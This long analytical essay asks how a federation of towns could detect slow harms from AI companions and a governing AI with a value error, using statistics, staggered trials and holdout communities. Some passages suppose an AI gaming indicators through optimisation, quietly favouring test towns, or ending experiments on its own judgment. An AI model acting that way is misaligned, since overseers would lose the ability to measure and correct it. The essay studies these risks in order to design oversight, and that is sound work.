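A town would probably have too little data in any case. Suppose researchers have 20 yearly figures and want to know whether *a* rose from 0.5 in the first ten years to 0.7 in the second. The standard error of that difference is roughly 0.35, so they couldn't distinguish a rise of 0.2 from chance. Monthly figures would help, but only for things that change from month to month.

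The harm from the digital companions may also be gradual. If each year's children are slightly worse at settling quarrels than the last, the town declines steadily and there may be no tipping point to detect. The companions would even make the town's recovery from shocks look faster, because they would smooth over every dispute within hours. Researchers need to know how well people would handle shocks alone, but they would be measuring how well the companions handle them.

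### Why value errors are a hard case

People who turn 50 in 2026 were 15 in 1991, when teenagers had to settle their own quarrels. Their records show what a calm adolescence led to under those conditions. A teenager who had few quarrels then may well have been good at handling them, but in a town with companions, the reason may simply be a good companion. The same early measurement then reflects a different ability, so h(*s*) no longer applies. This failure of comparability is most likely with the policies that matter most, because they change how people grow up.

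An early indicator becomes less reliable if the AI chooses policies by their effect on it. In Sigerson and colleagues' study, one expert described how this happens on a platform. Past data might show that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise the early figure without making anybody more interested in the site. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical relations tend to break down when people use them for control, a problem now known as Goodhart's law.

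Here is a version with invented numbers. A policy can raise teenagers' well-being by giving them better lives or by removing small frustrations. Each point from better lives adds 1 point at 50, while each point from removing frustrations subtracts 0.2, because people learn less. In the past, half of a typical gain came from each source. A policy that raised well-being at 15 by 1 point therefore raised it at 50 by

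0.5 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4 points

Now an AI searches thousands of policies for those that raise well-being at 15 the most. Removing frustrations is easier than improving lives, so nine-tenths of the gain from the policies it finds comes from there. A gain of 1 point at 15 now leads to

0.1 − (0.2 × 0.9) = −0.08 points

The index still predicts a gain of 0.4. This can happen without the AI deceiving anyone or even knowing that the indicator is flawed, and a more capable AI will search more thoroughly.

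One defence is to use many indicators, since an AI that finds an easy way to raise one may not raise the others. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that tricks people into clicking but doesn't make them want the product. It would look successful if only clicks were counted, but also measuring how long people stay on the seller's website would reduce the error. The same reasoning applies to schools that teach to the test. Using many indicators helps less against an AI that can see them all and improve them all at once. People could withhold some measurements from it, but an AI that ran the schools and clinics would probably have similar data of its own.

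A policy may shape the standards people use to judge their lives, so even a perfect prediction of how they will rate their lives at 50 could help to justify a mistaken policy.

### Which indicators are worth watching

When people move away from a town, it can be a sign of a problem that nobody thought to measure. But departures mainly reflect harms that people can already feel, and they distort the averages of both the town people leave and the one they move to. An AI could also reduce departures by making it harder to leave, so researchers would have to measure how many people want to leave as well as how many do.

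The volume of dissent is harder to interpret, because fewer complaints could mean that people are content, that they have given up, or that companions talk them out of complaining. A better measure might be whether people can still explain what is wrong with a policy. Researchers could ask residents for the best case against companions and have people from another town judge the answers. If hardly anyone can make a good case after ten years, the town's approval is weaker evidence for the policy. Critics could also make predictions, for example that by a given date most twelve-year-olds in the town will be unable to organise a game without help. A critic whose predictions keep coming true deserves more attention, even if few people agree with her.

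Testing children would save the most time. In the original example, the harm took 20 years to become measurable because researchers looked at how adults run clubs and councils. They could instead switch off eight-year-olds' companions and ask the children to settle a quarrel. If the detection delay and response time stay at eight and five years, the total falls from 33 years to 21, which is four years before the point of no return. The other towns would still have to hold off longer than the two years they waited in the example.

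This kind of test worked for lead, whose effects Needleman could measure in children in their first years of school. It would have failed for DES, because most of the daughters who later developed cancer had seemed healthy as children. If people think that children ought to be able to settle their own quarrels, losing that ability is already a harm at eight, and people don't have to predict whether the children will learn to by 18. People can avoid many of the problems with indicators by measuring things they value for their own sake, as long as the AI doesn't decide what those things are.

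The most promising indicators may be those that show whether a policy can still be reversed. They don't require anyone to know whether the policy is harmful, or in what way. Suppose that when the companions arrive, 60 percent of adults know how to raise a child without one, and that the share falls by 2 points a year. If the town needs at least 10 percent to teach everyone else, it passes the point of no return in year 25. Ending the policy takes five years, during which the share falls by another 10 points, so the town has to decide while it is still at

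10 + (5 × 2) = 20 percent

It reaches that level in year 20. Residents would know the deadline long in advance and could postpone it by teaching more people the skill.

In practice, nobody would know that the threshold was 10 percent, and an AI could keep the figure high by certifying people who had never looked after a child alone. Trials would be harder to fake. For example, a group of families could live without companions for a month each year while researchers recorded how they managed. The federation could also track how long it took to end each policy after people voted to end it. If that time grew from two months to two years, people would be losing control over the AI, even if every other indicator was improving.

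The town can't use these measures to decide whether to give up the companions. In year 20, it knows that it is about to lose that choice, but the first children who had companions are only just becoming adults, and the evidence of harm is eight years away.

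## How likely is detection before the point of no return?

In the companions example, the town passed its point of no return in year 25, and people needed eight years to distinguish the harm from ordinary differences. Both numbers were invented. A real town would not know when it would pass that point, and its detection delay would depend on how bad the harm was and how many communities it could compare. A simple model can combine these uncertainties into a probability that people act in time. Its inputs are still invented, but the formula for the detection delay comes from an established branch of statistics.

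### Raising the alarm while data are still arriving

Sequential change detection is a set of methods for checking an outcome repeatedly without raising too many false alarms. It grew out of factory quality control, where inspectors wanted to know quickly when a machine had gone wrong but couldn't stop it for every odd reading.

Suppose researchers follow two similar towns, one with digital companions and one without, and measure the gap in civic participation between them every year. The gap normally varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 points. When the harm begins, it widens the gap by 1 point, or δ = 0.5 standard deviations. A single year's measurement is nearly useless for detecting the harm, because chance alone often moves the gap by more than 1 point.

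The statistician E. S. Page proposed a way to add up such weak evidence in 1954, the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM. Let *x* be how far this year's gap is above its usual level, in standard deviations. If the readings follow a bell curve, the year's score is

δ*x* − δ²/2 = 0.5*x* − 0.125

Researchers add each score to a running total, reset the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Before the harm begins, *x* averages 0, so the score averages −0.125 and the total stays low. After the harm begins, *x* averages 0.5, so the score averages +0.125 and the total tends to climb.

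*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a shift of only a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see in a plot of the data. CUSUM detected it after 60 readings. A lower threshold would have detected it sooner but also raised a false alarm nearly 400 readings before anything changed. A delay of 60 readings is one second for a sensor that records 60 a second, but 60 years for researchers who survey two towns once a year.

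In 1971 the American mathematician Gary Lorden worked out how well any such procedure can do. He fixed the average time between false alarms, γ, and looked for the rule with the shortest average delay in the worst case. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain his finding that CUSUM comes as close as possible to the best delay when γ is very large. For *k* independent pairs of towns, that delay is roughly

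detection delay ≈ ln γ ÷ (*k*δ²/2)

The top of the fraction is the amount of evidence needed for an alarm, and the bottom is the average amount that arrives each year. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same formula to the moment when a language model starts making things up. Each token, a word or piece of a word, supplies about 3.5 units of evidence, so with γ = 100 tokens the shortest possible delay is about 1.3 tokens. A pair of towns supplies 0.125 units a year. If people accept one false alarm per century on average, the delays are

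- one pair: 4.6 ÷ 0.125 ≈ 37 years
- four pairs: 4.6 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 9 years

Making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ. Allowing one false alarm per thousand years would raise the delays to about 55 and 14 years. If researchers tracked 100 outcomes and wanted only one false alarm per century across all of them, each outcome would need a γ of about 10,000 years, which would double the original delays. Smaller harms take much longer to detect, since halving δ quadruples the delay.

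### How far to trust the 37 and the 9

The formula is an approximation for very rare false alarms, and at one per century it is too pessimistic about the delay. It corresponds to a threshold of 4.6, which guarantees an average of at least 100 years between false alarms, but with one pair of towns the actual average would be about 1,400 years. If researchers lowered the threshold until false alarms came once a century, the average delay would be about 15 years with one pair and six years with four pairs.

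That calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that each year's random variation is independent of earlier years. If a bad harvest keeps people away from their clubs for three years, the second and third readings partly repeat the first. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) finds that CUSUM has trouble detecting shifts in such data. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) gives figures for a different procedure, which tests each sample separately. In one setting, it took an average of 19.1 samples to detect a change when readings were independent and 59.7 when successive readings had a correlation of 0.7.

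The formula can allow for this if its denominator counts only new evidence. If half of each year's deviation carries over to the next, each reading adds a third as much new evidence as an independent one would. Correcting for both the carry-over and the lower threshold gives delays of about 26 years for one pair and 12 for four. The earlier estimate of 37 years for one pair is therefore somewhat too long, and the estimate of nine years for four pairs is somewhat too short, but both are close enough for a rough model.

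The researchers also have to guess the size of the harm in advance. If the true harm is half the size they designed the score for, *x* averages 0.25 and the average score is exactly zero. The total then has no upward or downward trend, and with a threshold of 4.6 and one pair, the alarm takes about 110 years. Xie and colleagues describe two remedies, estimating the size of the harm from the incoming data or averaging over many possible sizes. Both are harder to compute, and a small harm still supplies little evidence with either one.

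A harm may also grow gradually, say by 0.05 standard deviations a year, reaching 0.5 after ten years and continuing to grow. Collecting 4.6 units of evidence then takes about 22 years with one pair and 14 with four. Quadrupling the number of pairs saves about a third of the time, compared with three-quarters when the harm appears all at once. Environmental scientists face similar waits. In *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) found that detecting a trend of 5 percent per decade can take from about ten to more than 20 years, depending on how much the data vary and how strongly one reading resembles the next.

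More years of data can't remove confounding. With only one pair of communities, researchers could wait 37 years for an alarm and still not know whether the companions or the closure of a large employer had caused it. Four pairs are much more convincing, because four such closures are unlikely in the same few years. Pairs that share a history or a market provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs.

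### The chance of acting in time

Let *T* be the sum of latency, detection delay and response time. Since nobody knows when the point of no return will come, suppose there is a constant risk λ of passing it each year. The chance of getting through *T* years without passing it is (1 − λ) multiplied by itself *T* times, which for small risks is close to

chance of acting in time ≈ exp(−λ*T*)

The point of no return is on average 100 years away at λ = 1 percent and 20 years away at λ = 5 percent. In the table, the slow harm has a latency of 25 years, the fast harm has a latency of two years, and ending the policy takes five years. All the inputs are illustrative, and the years are rounded.

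| Case | Latency | Detection delay | Response time | *T* | Chance at λ = 1% | Chance at λ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow harm, one pair | 25 | 37 | 5 | 67 | 51% | 4% |
| Slow harm, four pairs | 25 | 9 | 5 | 39 | 68% | 14% |
| Fast harm, one pair | 2 | 37 | 5 | 44 | 64% | 11% |
| Fast harm, four pairs | 2 | 9 | 5 | 16 | 85% | 45% |

These chances assume that the policy leaves the comparison group unharmed for 62 years in the first row (one town) and 34 years in the second (four towns). If the policy might harm those towns sooner, the true chances are lower.

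Saving a year in any part of *T* helps equally, so the part that matters most is the one that can be shortened most. With one pair, most of the delay is in detection, even for the slow harm. Adding three more pairs saves 28 years, far more than any reform of the response could. A fast harm with one pair is harder to stop in time than a slow harm with four pairs.

Once there are four pairs, latency is the largest part of *T* in the slow case. Even if researchers recognised the harm as soon as it began and the town ended the policy immediately, *T* would still be 25 years, and the chance of acting in time would be 78 percent at the lower risk and 29 percent at the higher. For the fast harm with four pairs, detection and response take up 14 of the 16 years, so better statistics and quicker institutions are worth paying for.

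The risk, λ, often matters more than any of the delays. For the slow harm with four pairs, cutting λ from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the chance of detection in time from 14 to 68 percent. To get the same improvement with λ at 5 percent, people would have to reduce *T* to about eight years, which is impossible when the harm takes 25 years to appear.

Nobody has a good estimate of λ. Someone who thinks 1 percent and 5 percent are equally likely should average the chances the formula gives for each, which comes to 41 percent for the slow harm with four pairs. Putting the average λ of 3 percent into the formula gives only 31 percent, because the formula isn't linear in λ.

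A constant risk also describes some policies poorly. It fits a danger that could strike in any year, such as a government using AI to make its power permanent, but the companions caused parents' skills to decline for decades before too few people had them. Suppose instead that the risk is zero for the first 20 years and 5 percent a year after that. With four pairs, the fast harm is then always caught in time, while the slow harm has a 39 percent chance of being caught because it produces nothing to measure until the 20 years without risk are over.

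### A century of change in a decade

MacAskill thinks AI could soon drive at least a hundred years of technological progress in ten. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he asks listeners to imagine that the technology of 1925 to 2025 had arrived in a decade while people thought and decided at their usual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than one day instead of 13. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the decisions, later said that with only a day to decide, the government would probably have acted much more aggressively.

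MacAskill worries that the parts of society don't all speed up together. If they did, the model's result would not change, because a tenfold rise in λ and a tenfold fall in *T* leave λ*T* unchanged. But someone born at the start of his accelerated decade would still be only ten years old at the end of it. His example is a trial of how diet early in life affects life expectancy, which would ideally take 70 years however clever the scientists were.

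How much this raises λ depends on the kind of loss. The tools for permanent political control might arrive ten times sooner, but people in a town would not necessarily forget how to raise children any faster. MacAskill could also be wrong about the pace. He acknowledges that superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, don't share many of his views. He trusts his own approach more because, in his informal judgment, people who reasoned in detail about Covid, solar power and AI have predicted better than people who expected past trends to continue.

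AI could also speed up the safeguard by analysing records from every town, suggesting explanations and helping people undo the damage. MacAskill agrees that AI advice could solve many of the new problems, and thinks it especially important that people learn to use it quickly. He expects companies to do so sooner than governments, which have to deal with privacy rules, procurement and the question of whether an AI's decisions would be legitimate. His interviewer suggested that Congress could sit around the clock, but he doubted that this would be nearly enough.

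### Which delays AI can shorten

The table covers the two harms with four pairs, starting from a risk of 1 percent. It then raises the risk tenfold and adds the benefits of AI one at a time. All the figures, including the tenfold ones, are illustrative.

| Situation | Slow harm | Fast harm |
|---|---|---|
| Present pace, λ = 1% | 68% | 85% |
| Risk rises to 10%, delays unchanged | 2% | 20% |
| AI also makes detection and response ten times faster | 7% | 71% |
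| AI also makes half of the permanent losses repairable, so λ = 5% | 27% | 84% |

The reply to MacAskill is nearly complete for the fast harm but not for the slow one, because 25 of the remaining 26.4 years are latency.

Even the faster detection in the third row is optimistic. To find the harm ten times sooner with the same four pairs, researchers would have to cut the random variation in their readings to about a third of its current level. AI could remove errors caused by bad surveys or missing records, but not the real fluctuations in the towns. Reading the data every day instead of every year wouldn't help much either, because these fluctuations mostly carry over from one day to the next. Rapid change could also make the towns less predictable. If the ordinary variation in the gap doubled, δ would fall by half and detection with four pairs would take 37 years again.

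AI might shorten the response more. It could plan how to end a policy, draft the laws and teach parents what they had forgotten. People would still need time to argue about whether they wanted this, and they might rightly refuse to hurry. In a society with a governing AI, the objections about procurement may no longer apply, but there is a more serious one. If the AI that analyses the towns shares the governing AI's value error, it may quickly conclude that nothing is wrong.

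Repair, by contrast, affects λ but not *T*. If people can relearn a skill from an AI that kept a good record of it, losing the skill is no longer a point of no return. Repair would help with lost knowledge and perhaps with some illnesses. It would do little for people who have lost the power to change course or no longer want to, and it could not change the childhood a 25-year-old has already had.

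That leaves latency, which people can shorten only by measuring the harm earlier. The test of eight-year-olds described above would cut the slow harm's latency from 25 years to eight. At the present pace and a risk of 1 percent, the chance of acting in time would rise from 68 to 80 percent. In the accelerated case with faster detection and response, where the risk is 10 percent, the chance would rise from 7 to 39 percent.

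## Can communities be arranged so that a warning comes in time?

The way communities are arranged cannot make a slow harm appear sooner. But it can affect how many communities are exposed to a policy while people wait to learn whether it is harmful, and how many can still refuse it once they know.

### Adopting in waves

Three of the federation's twelve towns could adopt the digital companions now, and the other nine could wait for the results. For the slow harm in the last section, latency, detection and response added up to about 40 years. If each wave of three towns waits that long for the previous wave's results, the second wave starts in year 40, the third in year 80 and the fourth in year 120. If the companions turn out to be as good as they looked, the nine waiting towns will together have missed 3 × (40 + 80 + 120) = 720 town-years of benefit.

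Two waves of six towns would forgo only 240 years of benefit and provide better evidence, since there are 924 ways to choose six adopters from twelve towns and only 220 ways to choose three. But the first wave would expose six towns, rather than three, to a harm that might be permanent. Smaller waves also let people check whether a result from the first towns holds elsewhere.

Having towns adopt in waves preserves the comparison group and postpones the point of no return for every town except the first to adopt. In the original companions example, detection takes eight years, response takes five, and each town passes its point of no return 25 years after adopting. If the harm has a latency of 20 years, the first three towns pass that point before the response is complete, however long the others wait.

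Waves can also overlap, as in staggered adoption. If they start ten years apart, the eight years of detection fit between one start and the next, and the last towns wait 30 years instead of 120. The risk of overlapping them depends on the latency, which nobody knows in advance.

| Latency | Waves permanently harmed if they start 10 years apart | Waves permanently harmed if they start 40 years apart |
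|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 30 years | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 40 years | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 50 years | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

### Two vaccine trials that outlasted the waiting

Medical researchers use a similar design, the stepped-wedge trial, in which groups start a treatment at different dates until all have it. One such trial, of a new hepatitis B vaccine, began in the Gambia in 1986. Hepatitis B infection in early childhood can lead to liver cancer decades later. The vaccine prevented infection, but nobody knew how long it would protect people or whether it would prevent the cancer.

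*The Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study (GHIS)* (2014), a report by the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, IARC, describes how vaccination teams began using the hepatitis B vaccine one after another between July 1986 and February 1990, because the country lacked the money and staff to start everywhere at once. Of the 124,577 children in the study, 61,065 received the vaccine. The Gambia has offered it to all newborns since February 1990.

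Researchers can still compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people born in the same few years. To tell the two groups apart decades later, the teams gave the tuberculosis vaccine, which leaves a scar, in the left forearm of children who received the hepatitis vaccine and in the right forearm of those who didn't. They also took prints of each child's hand and foot.

The researchers allowed for losing half the children to death, migration or failed record matching. They at first expected a clear answer about cancer to take more than 35 years, but later hoped to have one by 2017. In 2022, *The Global Impact of Hepatitis B Vaccination on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* noted that the cancer results had still not appeared. The timeline in Whittle's *20 years into the Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study* runs to 2035.

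Asian Scientist's *Neonatal HBV Vaccination Reduces Liver Cancer Risk* describes a trial in Qidong, a Chinese county with a high rate of liver cancer. Researchers randomly assigned 41 towns either to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B or not to, and after 30 years they estimated that vaccination gave 84 percent protection against liver cancer. About two-thirds of the group not vaccinated at birth had received the vaccine at ages 10 to 14, but this didn't ruin the comparison, because infections that begin after childhood rarely become chronic.

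The Gambian design required only short delays, since no district waited even four years. A federation could introduce companions for newborns in the same way and later compare adults born in the same year in early and late towns. But all twelve towns would have adopted by year 4, so the last would pass its point of no return in year 29, and the federation could not end the policy before year 33. It would learn what the companions had done too late for any town to act on it. A late result mattered much less for the vaccine, because the long-term effect that researchers were waiting to confirm was a benefit.

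### Who goes first?

Assigning the order of adoption at random helps with detection because it makes a permutation test valid and prevents anyone from choosing towns that are likely to do well. China has a long record of what happens when officials choose the sites instead.

Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, studied 633 policy experiments that central ministries began between 1980 and 2020. The government tries a policy in selected places, often in several rounds, before deciding whether to extend it to the whole country. Its planning agency says the sites should be "fairly representative", but in 80.7 percent of the experiments the test sites were richer on average than other places.

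Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this favourable selection to officials' incentives. Local leaders with good prospects of promotion were keener to take part, and ministers favoured places where they had political connections. The government also tended to avoid places with recent unrest.

Officials then tried harder than usual. Local governments spent about 5 percent more on the relevant area during an experiment, but other places made no such increase when the policy became national. The central government didn't fully allow for effort or luck. When a windfall from land sales doubled a test county's land revenue for a year, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national, although the windfall had nothing to do with how well the policy worked. After national adoption, places that resembled the test sites benefited more than others. Wang and Yang published a revised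 version of the study in 2025 and reached the same main conclusions.

One reform gave counties more control over their budgets. The first counties to try it were unusually rich, and richer counties grew faster under the reform while poorer ones did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that its average effect across the country would have been about zero. The experiment continued for more than ten rounds, reached many poorer counties and never became national policy. If the government had decided after the first rounds, it would have judged the reform mainly by its results in rich counties.

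An example with invented numbers shows how much it can help to choose trial towns by lottery. A policy adds 4 points in each of four rich towns and subtracts 2 points in each of eight poor ones, so its average effect is zero. A trial in three rich towns would find a gain of 4. A lottery among all twelve towns would pick three rich ones in only 4 of 220 possible draws, or less than 2 percent of the time.

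The Chinese experiments were still useful. About 46 percent of the policies never became national, so the trials filtered out some ideas, and many scholars credit the experiments with part of the country's economic rise. Starting where failure would do the least damage can also be sensible. But the average experiment lasted only 2.25 years, too short to reveal a harm that takes decades to appear, even at perfectly chosen sites.

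American states have a different problem, which is that few of their policies are designed to produce evidence. Wiseman and Owen say an experiment needs, among other things, a hypothesis, control of confounding variables, consistent data and repetition. But neighbouring states may differ in four or five parts of a policy at once, or one may adopt it during a boom and another during a recession. States often record results in incompatible ways, and may struggle even to find out each other's rules. A policy's sponsors also have little reason to pay for data that could prove them wrong.

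A central coordinator could fix much of this, but Wiseman and Owen consider random assignment generally "antithetical to federalism", because self-governing states choose their own policies. A compromise would be to hold the lottery only among towns that want the policy and agree to accept their place in the order. The results would then apply most directly to towns willing to enter such a lottery.

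### Holdout communities

A lottery determines which towns go first, but the last towns still have to wait. Holdout communities commit to waiting until an agreed date, which keeps a comparison group available but does not shorten any of the delays.

Technology companies do this with groups of users. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that sent people only relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group. At Pinterest, small alert badges raised daily use by 7 percent at first but by only 2.5 percent in the long run. A short test would have got the direction of the effect wrong at Facebook and overstated its size at Pinterest.

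Still, companies usually reserve long holdouts for the most important changes, because engineers have to maintain the old version and the users who keep it may miss out on something better. The experts in the study thought even a few long holdouts were worth running despite these drawbacks.

Companies also keep updating a product during the experiment, so a long holdout measures the combined effect of many versions. A test for slow harms would face the same difficulty. In year 28, the companion models that the adults grew up with would be long out of date. The governing AI could reply that it had fixed the problem years ago, and nobody could check this without waiting for another generation. Some towns could keep the original version, but their children would have to live with all its known faults.

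Holdouts also have to last. If each holdout has a 2 percent chance per year of giving up, about half will still be holding out after 34 years, when researchers detect the slow harm. The federation would have to start with eight holdouts to have four left on average. If the yearly chance is 5 percent, it would have to start with 23, nearly twice as many towns as it has.

Payments could persuade towns to stay, but the extra money might change the outcomes researchers are comparing, as extra spending did in the Chinese experiments. Paying the town after the final measurement reduces this effect, although people may borrow against the money they expect.

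### Smaller communities and different AIs

Having more communities mainly shortens the detection delay. By the formula in the last section, going from four independent pairs to eight would cut that delay for the slow harm from nine years to about five. The total would fall only from 39 years to 35, because 25 of those years are latency.

The federation could create more pairs by dividing its towns into districts and drawing lots within each town. Districts in the same town share an employer and a harvest, so much of their luck cancels out when researchers compare them. If their luck has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the gap between two such districts is half that of the gap between unrelated ones.

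The drawback is more contact between the groups. Children with companions would share playgrounds with children without them, and each group might pick up the other's habits. Some policies also can't be tested at this scale, since a district can hardly have its own courts or currency.

If one AI governs every town, an error in its values could leave no unharmed town for comparison. Giving different towns different AIs addresses this problem, but it also requires a compromise between the number of AIs and the number of towns each governs. With twelve AIs in twelve towns, each AI has only one town, so the smallest possible p-value for comparing it with the rest is 1/12. With three AIs in four towns each, the smallest p-value is 1/495, but only three AIs have a chance of avoiding the error.

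A lottery should decide which town gets which AI, because a town that chooses its own may pick one that already shares its values. The AIs would also need different developers and different training, or they might all make the same mistake. As a further precaution, people could govern at least one town without an AI. That town might be poorer or less well run, and its residents would give up any benefits of AI government, not just those of a single policy.

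### Keeping a way back

Preserving skills postpones the point of no return, though it doesn't make a warning come sooner. In the earlier example, the share of adults who could raise a child without a companion fell by 2 points a year, and the town needed that share to be 20 percent when it decided to end the policy. It could keep the share at 20 percent by teaching another 2 percent of adults every year, or 1,000 people in a town of 50,000 adults.

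The total of 33 years would then be short enough. Of all the designs, this one probably has the best balance of benefits and burdens, because it doesn't keep anyone from the companions. But the 1,000 adults must actually have the skill, so they would need to look after children without help, and some families would have to let them.

Records need similar care. More than 30 years after the Gambian trial began, IARC's report *The Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study (GHIS)* described how name changes and different spellings made it hard to match patients to the original lists. The researchers were checking old palm prints and footprints with Interpol's help. A federation would have to record who lived under which policy in a form that people could still read and trust after several changes of software.

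### The people who wait

The strongest objection to holdouts is that they may deny people something good. According to Whittle, 10 percent of Gambian children carried hepatitis B in the 1980s. At that rate, more than 6,000 of the roughly 63,500 unvaccinated children in the trial would have been carriers, and the vaccine could have protected most of them. In Qidong, the vaccine gave 84 percent protection against liver cancer, so the control group developed it at about six times the rate of the vaccinated group.

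The usual defence of the Gambian trial is that there wasn't enough vaccine, money or staff for everyone, so some children would have had to wait anyway. That doesn't apply to the companions if an AI can install them in every home on the same day. A better defence of making some towns wait is that nobody yet knows whether it is better to get the companions early or late. The towns that adopt first may be taking the greater risk, and everyone else benefits from it.

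This reply is weaker when the early benefit is certain and the later harm is only suspected. If companions clearly prevent suicides, some people in a holdout town will die who could have been saved. People could then try to separate out the useful part, for example by giving the holdouts a crisis service but not a companion that settles every quarrel. The comparison would be less complete, but it would still test the part of the policy that worries people.

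Neither the children who get companions nor those who go without can consent, and parents and governments always make such choices for them. But a holdout child goes without partly so that strangers can learn something, and people owe that child more than the argument that the other children didn't consent either. They could let families opt out, publish interim results, and offer the companions once the children were old enough that late adoption would no longer spoil the comparison, as was done with catch-up vaccination in Qidong. These measures would not help a child who had already been harmed by waiting.

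Communities also have a claim to copy what works for their neighbours. Brandeis described a state whose citizens had chosen their experiment, and he didn't suggest forbidding other states to follow. Voluntary agreements respect that claim better than compulsion does, but a 34-year agreement binds people who were children, or unborn, when their town signed it. The town should be able to vote on it again at fixed dates. The federation can recruit extra holdouts in case some leave, as the Gambian researchers allowed for losing half the children in their study, but it can't recruit 23 holdouts from twelve communities.

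Free movement causes a similar conflict. If a quarter of the people in each group switch to the other, and researchers still count everyone in their original group, the measured harm falls by about half. Detecting it with four pairs would then take about 37 years instead of nine. Closing the borders would make the comparison more accurate, but it would trap the people the safeguard is meant to protect. It is better to let them leave, follow them afterwards and accept the longer wait. The problem is smaller for policies that harm people in early childhood, because those who move as adults have already had most of their exposure.

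### Measuring an AI that runs the system

Wiseman and Owen propose a central coordinator to address badly designed experiments, but under a governing AI the obvious coordinator is the system being tested. Like other sponsors, it may see no reason to pay for the test. It could also give the test towns its best attention, as Chinese officials did, without intending to deceive anyone. If it judged the holdouts to be worse off, it might think it kind to end the experiment early.

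Independent measurement would therefore have to begin before the policy does. People outside the AI's control would choose which outcomes to measure, draw the lots in public and publish the rules for stopping. They would need their own budget, fixed for decades, and their own staff to interview people and test children. The AI will know which towns have companions, because it runs the companions, but the measurers can keep secret which families they will visit and some of the questions they will ask. Several institutions should hold copies of the original data, so that nobody can change the records later.

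The Gambian study shared the work among an international agency (IARC), the national government and a British research council, but it still had trouble with its measurements. When IARC brought in a specialist and better tests, nearly a fifth of the cases that would have been registered as liver cancer turned out to be something else. If such errors are equally common in both groups, a true protection of 84 percent would look like about 67 percent. These errors occurred even though nobody had any reason to falsify the records. Under a governing AI, the people measuring outcomes would have to repeat a sample of its diagnoses and school tests themselves.

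The measurers would also need the power to act on what they found. The safest rule is to end a policy on a set date unless the measurers and the town both agree to renew it, so that the AI can't keep it going by delaying a decision. Somebody other than the AI must be able to switch the companions off, and people must still control enough of the courts and the police to enforce the decision.

If the AI is willing to defeat these rules and has the means, no experimental design will stop it. But an AI can have a value error and still obey the rules. The AI in the companions example might argue against the holdouts every year and still leave them alone, as long as the people who set up the test never gave it the authority to end the test.

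## When is it worth waiting for the evidence?

A holdout community may go without a good policy for decades so that people can find out whether the policy is harmful. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much the policy would have helped, how bad the harm might be and how long the answer takes. In the 1970s, economists worked out the basic reasoning for decisions such as whether to clear a forest.

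### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced quasi-option value, the gain from keeping a choice open while information arrives. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) made a similar argument about a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests.

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farmland now or decide in 20 years (the figures are invented). Clearing it now earns 50 in the first 20 years and 50 afterwards. The standing forest is worth 20 in the first period. After that it is worth 150 if its plants turn out to contain useful medicines, which has a probability of 0.4, and 10 if they don't. The government has three options:

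- clear now: 50 + 50 = 100
- keep the forest for good: 20 + (0.4 × 150) + (0.6 × 10) = 86
- wait, then choose: 20 + (0.4 × 150) + (0.6 × 50) = 110

If the government had to decide once and for all, it should clear the forest, which is worth 100. But it does better to wait and clear the forest only if there are no medicines, which is worth 110. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is the amount that information adds to the value of leaving the forest alone for now, or 110 − 86 = 24. The measure preferred in OECD's *Quasi-option value* compares waiting with the best immediate decision, which gives 110 − 100 = 10.

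These two quantities have been confused before. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) answered a critic who thought quasi-option value could be negative by showing that it can't be, although the overall advantage of waiting can. If clearing the forest earned 80 in the first period instead of 50, it would be worth 130 in total, and the government should clear it at once. The information would still be worth 24, but the government would lose more than that by waiting.

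*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) emphasises that waiting can produce a better result on average, so the argument for waiting doesn't require anyone to dislike risk.

Economists disagree about how far the conclusion extends beyond all-or-nothing choices. If a government can clear any share of a forest, the prospect of learning more might sometimes lead it to clear more of it now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that earlier researchers exaggerated this problem by treating conditions that guarantee the conclusion as if they were required for it. They accept two exceptions but think these are probably unimportant in practice.

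### When waiting gains nothing

If nobody studies the plants, the government will know no more in 20 years than it does today. Waiting is then worth at most 86, and the government should clear the forest now. Waiting for information also gains nothing if the information could not change the decision. If the forest were worth at least 60 in the second period even without medicines, the government would keep it whatever the researchers found. Likewise, a town gains nothing by waiting for a study of its digital companions if it would keep them whatever the study showed.

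Sometimes people can learn about a policy only by trying it. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and agree that it strengthens the case for going ahead with at least part of an irreversible policy. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. But biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing the forest, and Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental decisions are more like the forest case.

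Slow social harms are usually more like the oil wells. Nobody can learn what companions do to adults who grew up with them unless some children grow up with them. If all twelve towns wait, they still won't know in 30 years. Fisher and Hanemann point out that people must then ask how much of the irreversible action they need to take to learn.

### A trial in one community out of ten

Suppose ten communities of equal size are considering a policy that is good with probability 0.8. If it is good, it is worth 1 a year to the ten communities together for 100 years. If it is bad, it causes them an irreversible loss of 300. These figures are invented too. Adopting the policy everywhere is worth

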